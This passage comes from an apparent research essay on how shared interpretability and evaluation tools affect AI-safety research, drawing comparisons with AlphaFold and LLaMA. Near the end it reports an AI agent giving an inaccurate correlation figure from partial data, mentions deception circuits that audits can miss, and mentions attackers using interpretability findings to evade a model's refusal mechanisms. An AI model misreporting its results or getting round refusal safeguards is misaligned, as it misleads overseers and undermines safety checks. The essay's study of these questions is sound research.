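In an invented example, the number of papers published each year rises from 100 to 132 for unsolved proteins and from 1,000 to 1,100 for solved ones. Papers about unsolved proteins therefore increase by 20% relative to papers about solved ones (1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1).

The real estimate was 16% to 25% over the whole period after the release, and 35% to 40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and papers about previously unsolved proteins were also more likely to cite AlphaFold. This is good evidence that a free release changed what scientists studied, but weaker evidence that they did more research in total, because some may have moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

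Hill and Stein also found no significant rise in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, although that estimate was imprecise. They suggest that biologists may need to learn more about these proteins before anyone can use them to develop drugs. Interpretability tools could similarly lead to more papers about models' internals long before anyone can use the findings to make a model safer.

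AlphaFold also shows how comparing users with non-users can mislead. Google DeepMind (2025) publicised an analysis in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. The Innovation Growth Lab, which did the analysis with Google DeepMind's support, described the results as associations. But Hill and Stein found that the total output of experimental structures had hardly changed. They cite other research in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which is one likely reason for the difference. People who use TransformerLens or Inspect may likewise have been more productive before they adopted the tools.

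*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) applied the before-and-after method to AI research. Meta made its language model LLaMA available to researchers in February 2023. Habibi compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with the activity of about 4,800 people who had contributed to projects outside AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and period.

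Of the three studies, this one is the closest to safety research in subject but the least convincing about cause. Interest in language models was already growing quickly, and GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, using only data from before GPT-4's release, but had no record of who had used LLaMA. More activity on GitHub also doesn't mean that results came sooner.

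The AlphaFold method could work for TransformerLens. It would compare the models the library supported before version 3.0, which correspond to the solved proteins, with the many that version 3.0 added, which correspond to the unsolved ones. If safety papers about the newly supported models increased faster than papers about the others, the library would be a plausible cause. The comparison would need to match models by age and popularity, because researchers tend to move to newer models anyway.

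### Would substitutes have appeared anyway?

In several cases they did. *eDIF* lists two other libraries, pyvene and baukit, that do some of the same work as TransformerLens. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents another, which covers more than 50 model variants. It gives equivalent parts of different models the same names while running the models' original code. Dumas released it about five months before TransformerLens 3.0 combined those two features.

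However, nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight, so Dumas could build it quickly partly because another team had already released the harder part. If one of these libraries had never existed, researchers would probably have lost little, because they could have used another, but they would have lost far more if none had existed. Someone deciding whether to fund one more library should care mainly about how much researchers would lose without that one.

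NNsight came out almost two years after TransformerLens, so the earliest TransformerLens users couldn't have used it instead. Without Inspect, teams running agent evaluations may have relied on many private systems rather than a single rival. UK AISI describes much of the surrounding infrastructure as "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". It was promoting its own tools, but Apollo and METR had each built a framework before adopting Inspect.

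With AI coding agents, building a substitute for a shared tool now takes much less work. A researcher can ask an agent to write hooks for a new model and may get most of a library's benefit within a day. If every group in the worked estimate could get 80% of the saving this way, the shared tool would save each group only 6 more hours and would need about 830 groups to break even. Agents don't reduce the computation needed to train a suite of autoencoders, so the case for releasing trained autoencoders has changed less.

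### Do tools draw people to small models and easy questions?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers deliberately chose tasks that were simple to define and study, and had less success with arbitrary ones. It uses the phrase "Streetlight Interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. A convenient tool could make this habit worse. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the smallest GPT-2 because so many researchers have studied it, but cautions that this model may work in qualitatively different ways from larger ones.

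Some findings from small models carry over to larger ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that circuits stayed similar across model sizes and as training continued. If that holds more widely, researchers could save a lot of computing by studying small models first. But the study covered only a few tasks that small models could do, and its authors thought harder tasks might well show different trends. The finding also doesn't help with behaviour that small models don't show, such as some forms of test recognition.

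In biology, easier access has made research more varied. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied agreements that gave scientists freer access to certain genetically engineered mice. Follow-on research increased, largely because scientists explored a wider range of questions. Hill and Stein similarly describe AlphaFold as a "floodlight" because it drew attention to proteins few people had studied.

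Coverage may explain much of the difference. AlphaFold's predictions included a huge number of neglected proteins, whereas the first Gemma Scope covered one family of models. Early TransformerLens also suited GPT-2 better than most newer models, which may partly explain the weak models in the NNsight team's survey. By this reasoning, TransformerLens 3.0 should widen research, and another set of autoencoders for a popular model may narrow it.

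### Do shared tools spread errors?

An error in a shared tool can affect many studies at once, as the loading error in SAELens could have done. It can also waste more time than the tool saves. In the worked estimate, a fault that wasted 20 hours for each of 500 groups would use up 10,000 hours, more than the 9,000 hours the tool had saved them.

Research teams' own code has many errors too. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one failure that affected reproducibility. Common causes were missing packages and mistakes in handling a model's internal components, which a well-tested library could help prevent.

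Human experts found 87 failures in these projects. An automatic reviewer that could run the code found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. In one case, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but repeat runs gave 0.72 because the agent had used only some of the examples. When the reviewer could read the report but not run the code, it agreed with the experts much less often. Automatic checks like this could also make it easier to find faults in shared tools, but Bai and colleagues tested theirs only on research projects.

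Biologists had a similar problem when they passed cell lines informally between laboratories. In the 1970s, researchers discovered that HeLa, a vigorous line of human cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Furman and Stern argue that a central library can reduce such errors because it has the equipment to test its materials and a reputation to protect. A shared software tool can also reduce errors if its maintainers have time to check it. Dumas included tests in nnterp so users can check whether it works correctly with their own models.

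### Does faster research make AI safer?

Faster research could also make people too confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 autoencoder latents most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that cause deception and concludes that the model is safer, but a latent with a harmless label could still contribute to deception. A tool that cut this analysis from a month to an afternoon would let many more teams make the same mistake.

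If interpretability research shows which internal components make a model refuse dangerous requests, attackers can look for prompts that don't activate them. Time and money spent on interpretability could also delay other safeguards. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents investigating a model gained no clear benefit from current interpretability tools compared with testing its behaviour.

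Barez and colleagues still oppose restricting interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders repeat studies and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden, as outsiders did with the released autoencoders. To limit false confidence, they want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and to test its behaviour as well. For example, a team that had checked only the most influential tenth of a model's components and connections would report finding no deception circuit among those, instead of claiming that the model had none.
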